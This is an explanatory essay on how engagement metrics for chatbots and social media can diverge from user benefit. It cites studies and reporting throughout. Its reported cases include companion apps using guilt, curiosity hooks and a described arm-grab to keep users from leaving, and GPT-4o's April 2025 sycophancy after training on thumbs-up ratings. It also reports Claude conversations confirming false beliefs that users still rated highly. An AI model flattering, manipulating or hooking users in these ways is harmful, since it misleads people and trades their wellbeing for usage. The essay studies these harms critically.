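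The wanting result partly reflects how the questions were worded. One of the statements about wanting described a strong desire to check social media on seeing one's phone, so we would expect the score to predict checking. The study also collected data at only one point in time, so it could not test whether wanting grows, as the theory proposes. Kirk and colleagues have since measured wanting and liking separately in a four-week trial with AI.

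Wadsley and Ihssen also measured indirectly how strongly people are drawn to social media, by timing how fast they pressed a key to move towards a logo on the screen. People took 666 milliseconds on average for social media logos and 784 for the logos of apps such as Maps and Weather. Those who were more strongly drawn to social media checked it slightly more often but did not have more signs of problematic use. Feeling drawn to these apps therefore seems to be normal among young adults and doesn't by itself indicate addiction.

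### Two selves with different preferences

Kleinberg and colleagues start with the example of a bowl of crisps at a party. A guest eats nearly all of them, so the host assumes the guest loves crisps and refills the bowl, but the guest may have been hoping someone would take it away. The researchers' argument doesn't rely on addiction or any particular theory of the brain.

In their model, a person using a feed has an impulsive self and a reflective self. The reflective self decides whether to visit at all. Once she is there, any item that appeals to the impulsive self carries her straight on to the next one. Only when an item has no such appeal does the reflective self get to decide whether to leave. Four quantities determine what happens:

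- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self.
- W is the value of what she would otherwise do in that time.
- q is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
- p is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

A visit has two phases. At first she gets something from each item, and this lasts for 1 ÷ (1 − q) items on average. Then she has had enough, but she can't leave until an item fails to hook her, which takes another p ÷ (1 − p) items on average. During this second phase she gains nothing and loses W on every item. So:

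items seen = 1 ÷ (1 − q) + p ÷ (1 − p)

net value = (v − W) ÷ (1 − q) − pW ÷ (1 − p)

Suppose each short video is worth 1.5 to a viewer, her time would otherwise be worth 1 per video, and q is 0.9. She wants to watch about ten videos. The platform then makes its videos harder to stop watching, but no better.

| Chance that a video hooks her (p) | Videos watched per visit | Net value of the visit |
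|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 13 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

Every change down to the fourth row looks like an improvement in the company's log. At 15 videos, though, the visit is worth no more to her than whatever she would have done instead. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if moreishness is all a platform can change, the setting that maximises time spent always leaves the user with a net value of zero. The next change would lengthen a visit to 19 videos and leave her with a loss of 4. She foresees this and quits, so the company loses one of its most engaged users without warning.

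The platform could also have reached 15 videos by making something she wanted to watch for longer. With no hooks and q at about 0.93, she would watch 15 videos and end up 7.5 better off. Her visit would be the same length in both cases, so the company can't tell from its length which kind of product it has made.

Moreishness isn't always bad. Suppose that videos that hook her more often are also better, so that v rises by the same amount as p. The value of a visit then rises from 5 at p = 0 to 9 at p = 0.5, but falls back to 5 at p = 0.9. Her visits get longer throughout, from 10 videos to 11 to 19.

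People who aren't acting on impulse can also spend more time on a product without getting more value from it, if the product takes longer to give them what they came for. Kleinberg and colleagues mention a long series of instructional videos where a single short one would have been enough. A chatbot that needs ten messages to answer a simple question would have the same effect.

The model is mathematical and doesn't show how common these cases are. It also assumes that the reflective self's view is the person's real preference. That is reasonable for somebody who keeps saying she wants to stop, but less obviously so for somebody who feels mildly guilty about a harmless pleasure. Reflective judgements can be too harsh as well as too kind. In Wadsley and Ihssen's sample, 30% believed they were addicted to social media, while 6% met the usual threshold on a questionnaire about it.

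### Steering an algorithm against one's own impulses

A user who notices the problem can try to train the algorithm by refusing what tempts her. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) works out how much patience this takes. In one example, a listener wants calm music while working but also loves a singer whose songs distract her. The listener's reflective self decides whether to play what the app suggests, and her impulsive self decides how long she listens. The app recommends whatever it expects to keep her listening longest, so it recommends the singer.

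To change the recommendations she has to turn the singer down and lose the enjoyment those songs would have given her. If the app's other listeners pull it strongly towards the singer, this is worth doing only if she looks far enough ahead:

suggestions she must look ahead > value of calm music ÷ (value of calm music − value of the singer)

If calm music is worth 10 to her and the singer 8, she has to look more than five suggestions ahead. If the singer is worth 9, she has to look more than ten ahead. She needs the most patience when the tempting option is nearly as good, because each refusal then gives up almost as much as it could gain. A listener without that much patience plays the singer every time, and her log looks like that of someone who preferred the singer.

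A "not interested" button would help, even if pressing it were a slight nuisance. Suppose the singer's songs keep her listening twice as long as calm music does, and pressing the button counts as a loss of 1 for her. In the first case, she would need to look only 3.5 suggestions ahead instead of five.

Shirali applies the same reasoning to a therapy chatbot that could run in an affirming mode, giving emotionally validating replies that lengthen conversations and delay progress. His result is also purely theoretical. It assumes that users know what each option is worth to them, but someone in therapy may not know whether she needs comfort or a challenge.

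### Telling the mechanisms apart

These explanations lead to different predictions about what would happen if Dora's evenings changed. If habit keeps her on the app, then moving the icon or spending a week at her sister's should cut her use sharply, and she should hardly miss it. If wanting keeps her on it, the week away might also be easy, but the urge should return when she sees a notification. Robinson and Berridge mention that flight attendants who smoke typically don't crave cigarettes on a long flight until it is nearly over and they can soon smoke.

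Wanting should also make people resourceful. People with drug addictions find new suppliers and new ways to get money, which an automatic routine can't explain. If the app were down, Dora would put the phone away if she used it out of habit, but look for another way in if she had a strong urge to use it. Uncertainty may also strengthen the urge, since rats are more attracted to a cue that is followed by food half the time than to one that always is. This may not carry over to chatbots, but researchers could test whether less predictable replies bring people back more often without making them happier.

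The two-selves model implies that Dora would stay longer than she planned. She would welcome a timer, and a pause in the conversation would often be enough to make her leave. Across all users, the model predicts longer visits but fewer visitors, because people with better things to do stay away first. Neither habit nor wanting clearly predicts that pattern.

The three problems are harder to separate in practice. Some researchers who explain addiction by habit say that addictive habits have a special "must do" quality, and Robinson and Berridge reply that this is the same thing as wanting. One person could also have all three problems at once.

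Repeated use remains good evidence of value in many ordinary cases. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximising time spent comes close to maximising the user's value when nothing on offer is very moreish and every item is worth about the same. A visit that a person plans and starts herself is also better evidence than the minutes that follow, because in their model she visits only if she expects to do at least as well as she would elsewhere. The evidence is weaker if a notification prompted the visit. It is also weaker if a clip starts playing on a page she opened for another reason, since she never chose to watch it.

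Even a planned visit to the app shows only what Dora expects to get from it, and the model assumes her expectation is correct. But she can compare an hour on the app only with the empty evenings she remembers, not with the choir she would have joined if those evenings had stayed empty.

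## How chatbot companies measure engagement and tune their products to it

The company behind Dora's app doesn't know about the choir either, because it has only its log and any ratings she gives. Companies compare these numbers across versions of a chatbot and tend to keep the version that scores best, so a flaw in a metric can lead to a flaw in the product.

### What the common metrics count

A turn is one message from the user and the chatbot's reply, and a session is one conversation. The average number of turns per session measures use, but an assistant that solves a problem in four turns scores worse than one that needs nine. The average can also fall as a product becomes more useful. Suppose a woman has one 23-turn chat with a chatbot every day, and its maker then adds ways to check the weather, play songs and control the lights. If she keeps up the daily chat and also makes three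 two-turn requests a day, each in its own session, her average drops from 23 turns to about 7.

Session length in minutes also measures use, but it can rise just because people wait longer for replies. Chai Research, which runs a companion app, delayed its chatbot's replies by one second and found that conversations had about 3% fewer turns, as Irvine, Boubert and colleagues report in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023). If a turn normally takes twenty seconds, the delay makes each turn 5% longer, so the average session would last nearly 2% longer even though people sent fewer messages and waited longer for each reply.

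Daily and monthly users are the people who open a product at least once in a day or a month. These counts also measure use, but they don't show how unevenly people use a product. If an app has one million daily users and ten million monthly users, its average monthly user opens it on three days a month. That could mean that nearly everyone opens it on about three days, or that about 700,000 people open it every day and the other 9.3 million open it once.

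Retention is the share of new users who are still using the product after a set time. Chai counts the people who use its app on the thirtieth day after their first conversation. This still measures use, although coming back usually takes more of a decision than staying on. It can also misclassify people, counting someone who opens the app every seventh day as lost and someone who opens it on day 30 to cancel a subscription as retained.

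Thumbs-up and star ratings come closer to measuring gratifications obtained (GO), or satisfaction when people are judging the whole experience. They record a reaction in the moment, and only from people who choose to respond. Ratings can also be so uniformly high that a company learns little from them. On Chai's four-star scale, 84% of ratings were four stars and fewer than 2% were one star.

### XiaoIce and the long conversation

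Microsoft launched XiaoIce in China in May 2014 as a companion people could talk to in messaging apps such as WeChat. Its developers measured its success by turns per session, as Zhou, Li and colleagues explain in *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (2018). They treated a chat as a series of decisions about what to say next and looked for the choices that would bring the most turns. For example, XiaoIce could change the subject when a conversation stalled, or suggest an outing after answering a question about the weather.

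XiaoIce's average rose from 5 turns per session in 2014 to 23 in 2016, and was still 23 in 2018. Digital assistants of the time averaged between 1 and 3, and conversations between people averaged 9 in Microsoft's own user study. *From Eliza to XiaoIce* (2018), an earlier paper on the same chatbot, concluded that the high turn counts and long sessions "demonstrate the value of XiaoIce to users in their daily lives". The longest of those sessions ran to 7,151 turns over 29 and a half hours, which is hard to interpret as a sign that the user was doing well.

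The developers knew that a chatbot could inflate the number of turns. A reply such as "I don't understand, what do you mean?" prompts another message from the user but makes the chatbot a dull companion. Zhou and colleagues therefore averaged turns per session over one to six months, reasoning that bored people would not come back. This doesn't fully solve the problem, because people who leave also stop contributing sessions to the average. Suppose half of all sessions last 30 turns and half last 10, for an average of 20. If everyone who has the short sessions stops using the chatbot, the average rises to 30.

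Such a loss should show up in the number of active users, which Microsoft also tracked. But the 660 million users it called "active" were subscribers, and a person can stop talking to a chatbot without unsubscribing. According to *Neural Approaches to Conversational Information Retrieval* (2022), other information services use the number of sessions per person as their long-term measure and treat turns per session as a short-term signal.

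Microsoft made some design choices that could lower its own engagement measure. It gave XiaoIce about 230 skills, including many for everyday tasks that tend to shorten conversations, because it expected people to trust a useful companion more. It also set a 30-minute timeout on sessions to protect users' health.

One conversation that XiaoIce's developers present as a success begins with a user saying good night, exhausted from waiting for a late train. The chatbot replied that it wasn't sleepy yet. It soon suggested going to bed, but the conversation went on for more than a dozen turns. The developers say the exchange helped her regain her confidence after a break-up, which may be true, but their evidence is the transcript.

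### Chai's reward for keeping people talking

Chai went further and trained a second AI model, called a reward model, to predict engagement. The chatbot was a small language model that Chai had trained further on novels, because ordinary conversation data had made it dull. For each message from a user, the chatbot wrote four possible replies, the reward model scored them, and the user received the one with the highest score.

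The reward model learned from millions of past conversations in which the company had labelled each reply a success or a failure. In the simplest version, a reply counted as a success only if the user wrote back. The last reply in every conversation therefore counted as a failure, even if it gave the user the advice they had come for.

Another version counted a reply as a failure if the user pressed the button for a different one. Irvine and colleagues compared these targets, and a combination of the two, in an A/B test, which randomly assigns people to different versions of a product. The table shows how each group of new users differed over thirty days from a group whose chatbot had no reward model.

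| What the reward model predicted | Turns per conversation | Users retained on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user will write back | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user won't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The target that lengthened conversations most improved retention least. The margins of error on the retention figures are about 4.5 points, so the exact difference is uncertain, but a chatbot that annoyed people less seems to have brought more of them back than one that kept them talking. The figures are relative changes, so if 10 in every 100 new users would have been active on day 30 anyway, a 30% improvement raises that to 13.

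Star ratings were a weaker target. A reward model that predicted four-star ratings made no clear difference to conversation length, while one that predicted at least two stars raised it by about 9%. Because so many ratings were the maximum, the few bad ones provided the useful information.

An A/B test is a randomised experiment, so Chai could be confident that its reward models caused these changes. The company also had the comparison group it needed to measure benefit to users, but it did not report whether either group felt less lonely, slept better or saw more of their friends.

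### What happens when users say goodbye

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how companion apps respond when users try to leave. Across three sets of real chatbot conversations, users said goodbye in 12% to 23% of them, and were more likely to do so in longer conversations. A goodbye is therefore a clear signal that the user is about to leave, and it comes at the last moment when the chatbot can still prolong the session.

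Researchers had an AI model play the user on six popular apps, exchange four messages with the companion and then say it was leaving. They did this 200 times per app. On five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of replies to the goodbye used an emotional appeal, such as guilt or a hint of something the user would miss. The rates were 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, a wellness companion called Flourish, never used one.

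This audit doesn't show whether anyone at these companies chose the tactic. A model could have learned it from melodramatic fiction, or from training that counts goodbyes as failures. Chai had published a training method of that kind, yet it had the lowest rate of the five.

To test whether the appeals work, the researchers asked 1,161 American adults to chat with a companion for fifteen minutes and then say goodbye. Each person received one of six replies at random and could leave or keep talking. In a separate study, other people read one of these exchanges and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

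| Reply to the goodbye | Seconds stayed | Messages sent | Intention to quit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A neutral farewell | 16 | 0.23 | 46 |
| "I want to say one more thing" | 98 | 3.60 | 43 |
| Grabbing the user's arm | 63 | 1.59 | 74 |
| Demanding an answer | 55 | 1.46 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 0.98 | 48 |
| "I exist solely for you" | 42 | 0.93 | 70 |

Curiosity explained why the promise of "one more thing" worked, and anger explained some of the extra messages in every group. Enjoyment did not explain the extra time. In a follow-up with 1,160 people, the promise raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 out of 100, while expected enjoyment stayed at about 57. The enjoyment questions were about whether continuing had seemed likely to be fun when the reply arrived, not how people felt about the extra time afterwards.

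De Freitas and colleagues also read 250 conversations in which people had answered one of the five appeals. About 75% of those people repeated that they were leaving, and 43% were just being polite. One person, whose companion had described grabbing them by the arm, offered to talk again after 8 p.m. All of these replies added turns and session time to a company's log.

The effect is small in absolute terms, at most about 80 extra seconds, and the participants were paid and had no earlier relationship with the chatbot. People who are attached to a companion might be easier to keep in a conversation, or harder because they are more used to its habits. The effect was the same whether participants had talked with the chatbot for five minutes or fifteen beforehand, so it doesn't depend on a long acquaintance.

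### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up

User ratings can also mislead a company. OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models by scoring their answers with several reward signals and making the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. For an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it tended to agree with or flatter people at the expense of accuracy or good advice. It also fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

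OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and that the update weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The company had also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and it suspected that several changes had combined to cause the problem. User feedback probably contributed, but OpenAI did not determine how much.

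Before release, automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and it released the model based on the users' response despite the testers' concerns. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with flattery that users tire of, but users can also be satisfied over the long term without benefiting.

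The New York Times gave a less comfortable account after interviewing more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns, but the company overruled them when A/B tests showed that users kept coming back, according to Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*. If so, return visits counted for at least as much as ratings. The Times article, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), also describes a wave of emails that OpenAI's leaders received that March from people who were having incredible conversations with the chatbot, which the leaders could easily have mistaken for praise.

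The Decoder reports that the newspaper identified nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine were hospitalized and three died. Case reports can't show how many of these crises would have happened without ChatGPT. An A/B test would probably have missed them. If a product seriously harms one user in 100,000, a test on 10,000 users has about a 90% chance of including no one who is seriously harmed.

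### Do people rate harmful conversations more highly?

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar problem in conversations with Claude, the chatbot made by Anthropic, where several of them work. They say a conversation has "disempowerment potential" if it could lead someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really theirs, or take actions they would not stand by. Examples include Claude confirming a user's theory of persecution, calling their partner "toxic", or writing a romantic message for them to send word for word.

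In 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, Anthropic found severe potential for false beliefs in about 1 in 1,300, for distorted value judgements in 1 in 2,100, and for distorted actions in 1 in 6,000. Mild cases of each kind appeared in roughly 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 conversations.

The researchers then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms received a larger share of thumbs-ups than the average conversation. The pattern held across topics, so more generous ratings for conversations about personal matters don't fully explain it.

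Ratings did fall below average where there were signs that people had acted against their own values or adopted judgements that weren't theirs. Some had sent a message that Claude wrote and regretted it at once. The low ratings partly reflect how the group was defined, since conversations were often included because people expressed regret. More worryingly, ratings stayed above average when people appeared to have adopted false beliefs. Someone who has come to believe a conspiracy theory has no reason to rate the chatbot that confirmed it poorly.

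This is evidence about potential harm, and another Claude model did the classifying. People who press a rating button may differ from those who don't. Sharma and colleagues also could not observe how the same people would have rated a more cautious answer. A company would need to know that before concluding that the ratings caused a model's behaviour.

The researchers did test one step of that process. AI companies often train a preference model to predict which answers people will favour, then use it to train the chatbot. The researchers wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, had Claude produce 32 answers to each, and used a preference model to pick the best. Stronger selection hardly changed the share of disempowering answers. This preference model was trained for honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, which may have offset users' tendency to rate disempowering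 answers more highly, but it did not reduce the problem.

### What companies say, and what pays

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI says it cares more about whether people leave having done what they came for than about how long they stay, and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. ChatGPT also began suggesting breaks during long sessions. Under XiaoIce's measure, by contrast, a shorter conversation was a worse one.

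But in the same statement, OpenAI says it pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because this shows that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. This is the revealed-preference argument again. If the New York Times is right, a few months earlier OpenAI had given this metric more weight than the warnings about GPT-4o.

The commercial argument for serving users well is that they will leave a product that fails them. OpenAI argues that people who get real help will want more of it and subscribe long-term. Chai's experiment offers some support for this, since avoiding bad replies improved retention more than prolonging conversations did. So does the goodbye study, in which a chatbot's pleading and grabbing raised people's stated intention to quit by 24 and 28 points, respectively.

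The argument only works if users notice the failure. The promise of "one more thing" kept people longest and did not increase their desire to quit. Users who had formed new false beliefs kept giving Claude good ratings. Even when people judge their visits correctly, as in Kleinberg and colleagues' model of inconsistent preferences, a company can take away everything they gain before they leave.

Subscriptions and advertising give companies somewhat different incentives. A flat monthly fee brings in the same amount whether a subscriber talks for ten minutes or ten hours, and every extra reply uses computing power that the company must pay for. Longer conversations therefore increase subscription revenue only if they lead people to renew. People renew a service that helps them, but they may also renew because they feel unable to do without it.

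Advertising has become a large business for ChatGPT in less than a year. OpenAI launched it in February 2026, and by the end of August it was earning revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion and helping to pay for free access, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* reports more than 100,000 advertisers by October. In early December, OpenAI's finance chief put the annual rate at $3 billion after the Cyber Monday sales, up from $2 billion before the holiday period (EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026)). These rates scale up recent sales to a full year, so the holiday jump may not last.

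A company can show adverts only while people are using its product, so advertising gives it a more direct reason than subscriptions do to want visits and time. But some minutes are worth more than others. ChatGPT's advertising system works out what a person wants over several turns and then runs an auction among advertisers, as Osmundson describes in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (2026). Five minutes spent choosing a sofa are therefore probably worth more to OpenAI than an hour of late-night conversation for company. Advertisers also expect sales, and in August some agencies complained that they weren't seeing results, according to MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026).

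Conversations on companion apps give advertisers fewer purchases to target, and most of these apps combine several sources of income. When De Freitas and colleagues audited them in 2025, PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai carried adverts, and every app except Flourish sold premium extras. Among the five apps that used emotional appeals, the three with adverts had both the highest and the lowest rates, so advertising alone doesn't seem to explain the tactic. Flourish, which also had no adverts, is a public benefit corporation, a company with a legal duty to consider more than profit.

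## What chatbot users say they seek and get

A company's logs record what people do with a chatbot, but researchers have to ask users what they want from it and what they think it gives them. They have done so since 2017, mostly by surveying people who already use the product, and few have asked about both gratifications sought (GS) and gratifications obtained (GO).

### What people come for

For *Why people use chatbots* (2017), Brandtzaeg and Følstad asked Americans aged 16 to 55 to describe in their own words their main reason for using chatbots. They knew of no earlier study of the question. They excluded 155 of the 301 people who said they had used a chatbot, because their answers seemed to be about messaging apps in general. Of the remaining 146, 68% wanted quick, convenient help or information, while 29 people mentioned entertainment and 18 gave a social reason. One person liked chatbots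 because "you won't feel stupid asking important questions".

This study measured only gratifications sought. Even that measure is imprecise, because the respondents already used chatbots and knew what they were good for. Brandtzaeg and Følstad also use "gratification" and "motivation" almost interchangeably, a habit that led the early radio researchers to circular explanations.

*The Heterogeneous Effects of AI Companionship* (Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes, 2025) asked 404 regular users of companion apps such as My AI, Character.AI and Replika why they had started using them and, separately, why they continued. Companionship made up only 12% of the answers about starting and 10% of those about continuing. Curiosity about the technology was more common, at 31% and 21%, as was entertainment, at 26% and 24%.

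Liu and colleagues describe the 12% who started because they wanted company as a share of participants, but their chart labels it as a share of responses. The chart is probably right, because the percentages for the five reasons for starting add up to about 95%. Shares of participants would be unlikely to total so close to 100% if each person could tick several reasons. The share of people who wanted company is therefore probably higher than 12%, and would be about 24% if the average person ticked two reasons.

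The question about why people started measures the gratifications they remember seeking. The question about why they continued is harder to classify, because the reason may be a reward they have had or one they still hope for. Neither question measures how much companionship anyone got. The small drop in companionship as a reason could mean that some people gave up on finding it in a chatbot, or that they found it and then stayed for other reasons.

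*Digital Companionship* (Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues, 2026) compared 101 ChatGPT users with 101 Replika users, all of whom used their chatbot for more than three hours a week. Each person ranked sixteen roles the chatbot might play. In the table, a score of 16 would mean that everyone ranked the role first.

| Role | ChatGPT users | Replika users |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 14.2 | 10.0 |
| Advisor | 12.9 | 10.6 |
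| Teammate | 9.9 | 9.3 |
| Therapist | 8.1 | 10.1 |
| Friend | 7.2 | 13.0 |
| Romantic or other partner | 2.7 | 10.0 |

People use Replika and ChatGPT differently, but Replika users ranked "assistant" as highly as "partner". Manoli and colleagues also interviewed 15 users of each chatbot. About half of the Replika users used it for practical tasks such as help with writing, and about a third of the ChatGPT users confided in it. One man first asked ChatGPT medical questions about his son's chronic condition and later turned to it for emotional support. Replika users were more depressed on average, but the two groups had broadly similar personalities.

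The rankings show how people treat a chatbot, which differs somewhat from what they sought or obtained, but the interviews do cover gratifications obtained. All 15 Replika users described benefits to their mental health, while roughly a third of the interviewees across both products also described harms, including shame about the relationship. One woman, who rarely went out because of a visible disability, had worked out a plan with her Replika for leaving the house more. The same chatbot once produced sexually violent text that gave her nightmares for days. A single satisfaction rating from her would combine the benefit and the harm.

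Another Replika user, a divorced father, stopped looking for human dates as soon as he met his companion, because it gave him all he needed "without the hassle". Judging by his account, he got what he sought. Whether he is better off depends on how the dates would have gone. He thought romance was no longer realistic while he was raising a child. He may be right, but because he has stopped trying to date, he no longer gets evidence that could change his mind.

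### Rewards that people did not go looking for

Eom and Renner (2026), in *Interpersonalized Affordances*, asked about both gratifications sought and obtained, but only in retrospect. They interviewed 20 people who had used AI for companionship for four months to five years. Some used dedicated apps and others general chatbots such as ChatGPT or Claude. Participants described four kinds of reward: relief from distress, the freedom to say things without being judged, the sense that someone was listening, and affirmation of who they were.

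The interviewees linked these rewards to particular features. Constant availability mattered most for people in distress. One person would talk to a companion at two in the morning about worries that felt too repetitive to bring to friends. The chatbot's memory made people feel known. Another user's chatbot had stored a conversation with somebody who had since died, and the user found it comforting when the chatbot mentioned that person. Personalised answers also helped, as did the way the chatbot engaged with whatever people told it.

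Eom and Renner argue that such features are rewarding because people interpret them as a companion's personal qualities. When the software retrieves an earlier message, the user thinks that her companion remembered it. On this account, a feature can become more rewarding as the shared history grows, so a survey of new users would miss part of what long-term users get.

Not all of their interviewees were isolated. One recently divorced person dealt with more than a hundred people a day at work but missed deep conversations. Herzog had similarly found that women who followed radio serials belonged to clubs about as often as women who didn't. People can apparently want company from a medium without lacking it elsewhere, at least when company is measured by number of contacts.

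What people sought also changed with use. One interviewee created a character to help with a new job in healthcare, talked to her every day, and eventually began calling her a friend. Another started by asking for a cookie recipe and ended up relying on several chatbots for emotional support. In the expectancy-value model, when people obtain a gratification they hadn't sought, their beliefs about what the medium offers change, and they may then start to seek it.

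Other people used their companions less over time. After getting married, one user checked on a companion only now and then, "like a little zoo that lives in my computer". Another used a therapeutic chatbot every day for six months to make sense of social situations, then deleted it after realising that they could manage alone, an outcome they compared to successful therapy. The company's log would record this person as a lost user, the same as someone who had left in disgust.

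These accounts are good evidence of what users think happened but weaker evidence of what they originally wanted, because people who know the outcome may remember having wanted it. Eom and Renner recruited through Reddit forums about AI companionship, which people who tried a companion once and disliked it have little reason to join. The researchers say the interviews can't establish whether companions improve well-being. The person who deleted the therapeutic chatbot might have learned to read social situations in those six months without it.

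*How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) lists four familiar gratifications that students can get from the chatbot, namely efficiency, enjoyment, company and a sense of creating something together. It then adds "repair gratification", which comes from how ChatGPT behaves after an exchange has gone wrong. This one seems impossible to seek in advance, because hardly anyone opens a chatbot hoping for a bad answer, so a list of gratifications sought would leave it out. A student could be pleased with how ChatGPT corrected a mistake even though a right answer the first time would have served her better, and the correction would also add turns to the log.

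### Feeling close to a chatbot and feeling lonely

Sahandi and Banks (2026), in *Self-Expansion Through AI*, compared a perceived reward with a broader measure of how people were doing. They reanalysed a survey of 467 British and American adults who used AI for social purposes. Three-quarters of these adults had named a general-purpose chatbot as their companion. Sahandi and Banks sorted them using latent profile analysis, a statistical method that looks for groups of people who give similar combinations of answers.

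Sahandi and Banks sorted people into five profiles using five measures: how much practical usefulness motivated them, how enriching the exchanges felt, how closely bonded and in tune with the AI they felt, how strongly they believed it could have feelings, and how much they felt it overlapped with their own self. Six profiles fitted the data better on several statistical measures, but the extra one only split existing groups without revealing a new kind of relationship.

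The table orders the profiles from the most distant relationship to the closest. "Relatedness" is how much interacting with the AI satisfied the need to feel close to others and cared for. "Loneliness" is how often, over the previous two weeks, people lacked companionship, felt left out or felt isolated. Both use a seven-point scale.

| Profile | Share of users | Relatedness | Loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|
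| Objectified-utilitarian | 8% | 2.7 | 4.1 |
| Disengaged-utilitarian | 27% | 3.1 | 3.4 |
| Neutral-utilitarian | 22% | 4.3 | 3.9 |
| Intimate-casual | 36% | 5.1 | 3.4 |
| Intimate-bonded | 6.5% | 6.0 | 2.6 |

Relatedness rose with each step toward a closer bond. Loneliness was lowest among the few people with the closest bonds but showed no steady trend across the other profiles. People in the intimate-casual group were as lonely as those in the disengaged group, although they scored two points higher on relatedness. Profiles accounted for 34% of the differences between people in relatedness but only 4% of the differences in loneliness. With profile held constant, weekly hours of use did not significantly predict either.

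The relatedness score is close to a gratification obtained, because it is based on questions about what interacting with the AI does for the person. The loneliness questions cover the person's whole life, and someone can feel cared for by a chatbot but still feel left out by everybody else. The gap between 34% and 4% therefore reflects a difference between the reward people perceive and at least one thing that reward might improve.

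Some of that gap comes from the questions. Sahandi and Banks formed the profiles partly from answers about how close people felt to the AI, and the relatedness questions cover something very similar. The loneliness questions don't mention AI, so one would expect the profiles to have a weaker connection with loneliness than with relatedness, even if companions helped a good deal.

A loneliness score also doesn't measure benefit. Two groups could both score 3.4 even if the AI had made only one of them less lonely, and the scores wouldn't show that gain. The low score in the closest group could also suggest a benefit where there was none. Those people may have had good friends all along, or they may get close to others easily, including chatbots.

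Sahandi and Banks acknowledge that they can't tell whether the closer bond or the lower loneliness came first. A closer bond might reduce loneliness, lower loneliness might make a bond easier to form, or a third factor such as temperament might do both. Because they used someone else's data, they were limited to the questions in the original survey. The bigger difficulty is that the survey questioned only current users, and only once. Reanalysis can't show how lonely these users were before they started, or how they compare with people who tried a companion and quit and similar people who never tried one, because those data weren't collected.

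The survey by Liu and colleagues has the same limitation, and it also found little connection between use and loneliness. People who had longer sessions were very slightly lonelier (a correlation of .10), but how often people used a companion had no clear link to loneliness. Session length no longer predicted loneliness after Liu and colleagues accounted for personality, social ties and other factors. Their model explained about half of the variation in loneliness, and its strongest predictors were neuroticism and social network size.

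Liu and colleagues also sorted their users into seven groups. The "fulfilled dependent users" had some of the longest sessions and showed many signs of problematic use, yet they were less lonely than average and said that chatbots had improved their dealings with other people. The "lonely moderate users" showed about as many signs of problematic use but were much lonelier. A warning system based on problematic use alone would treat the two groups alike.

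The groups overlap, though. On a standard measure of how well people fit their assigned group, the average score was just below zero, which means that a typical user was about as close to a neighbouring group as to their own. The differences in loneliness between groups are also less surprising than they look, because the researchers chose the characteristics used to sort people partly because they correlated with the study's main variables.

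### Surveys that stop at satisfaction

Most survey research on chatbot gratifications doesn't measure loneliness or similar outcomes. Shao, Kim and Zhao (2025), in *Cross-industry insights into AI chatbot experience*, surveyed 789 Americans who had used chatbots from retailers, financial services and information companies. They measured gratifications obtained and used them to predict satisfaction. Convenience was the strongest predictor, and getting information predicted satisfaction only in financial services.

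Satisfaction may be a reasonable measure of benefit when a customer asks a chatbot about a late parcel, because she can see whether the parcel arrives. It is a worse measure when someone asks a bank's chatbot about a loan, because she may like a fast, clear answer and not find out for years that another loan would have cost her less. Companionship is more like the loan, since users may be satisfied long before they can tell whether it has helped them.

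A second study, *How personal anticipations and perceived gratifications influence continuous use intention* (2026), surveyed 581 chatbot users. It linked users' anticipations to how innovative they found the chatbot, and their gratifications to how actively involved they were. Perceived innovativeness and active involvement both predicted the intention to keep using chatbots. The reported results don't compare gratifications sought with gratifications obtained, though the title suggests they would. By treating the intention to continue, which is a user's own forecast of an engagement metric, as the final outcome, the study assumes that more use is good.

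Scherr, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining the use of AI chatbots as context alignment*, studied use as the outcome. They surveyed 5,096 people in mainland China, Germany, Hong Kong, Japan and the United States, and found that the features people perceived in chatbots, such as anonymity or emotional assistance, predicted where they used them. This is closer to gratifications sought than to gratifications obtained. It is a reasonable thing to study, but the result isn't evidence that the features benefited people.

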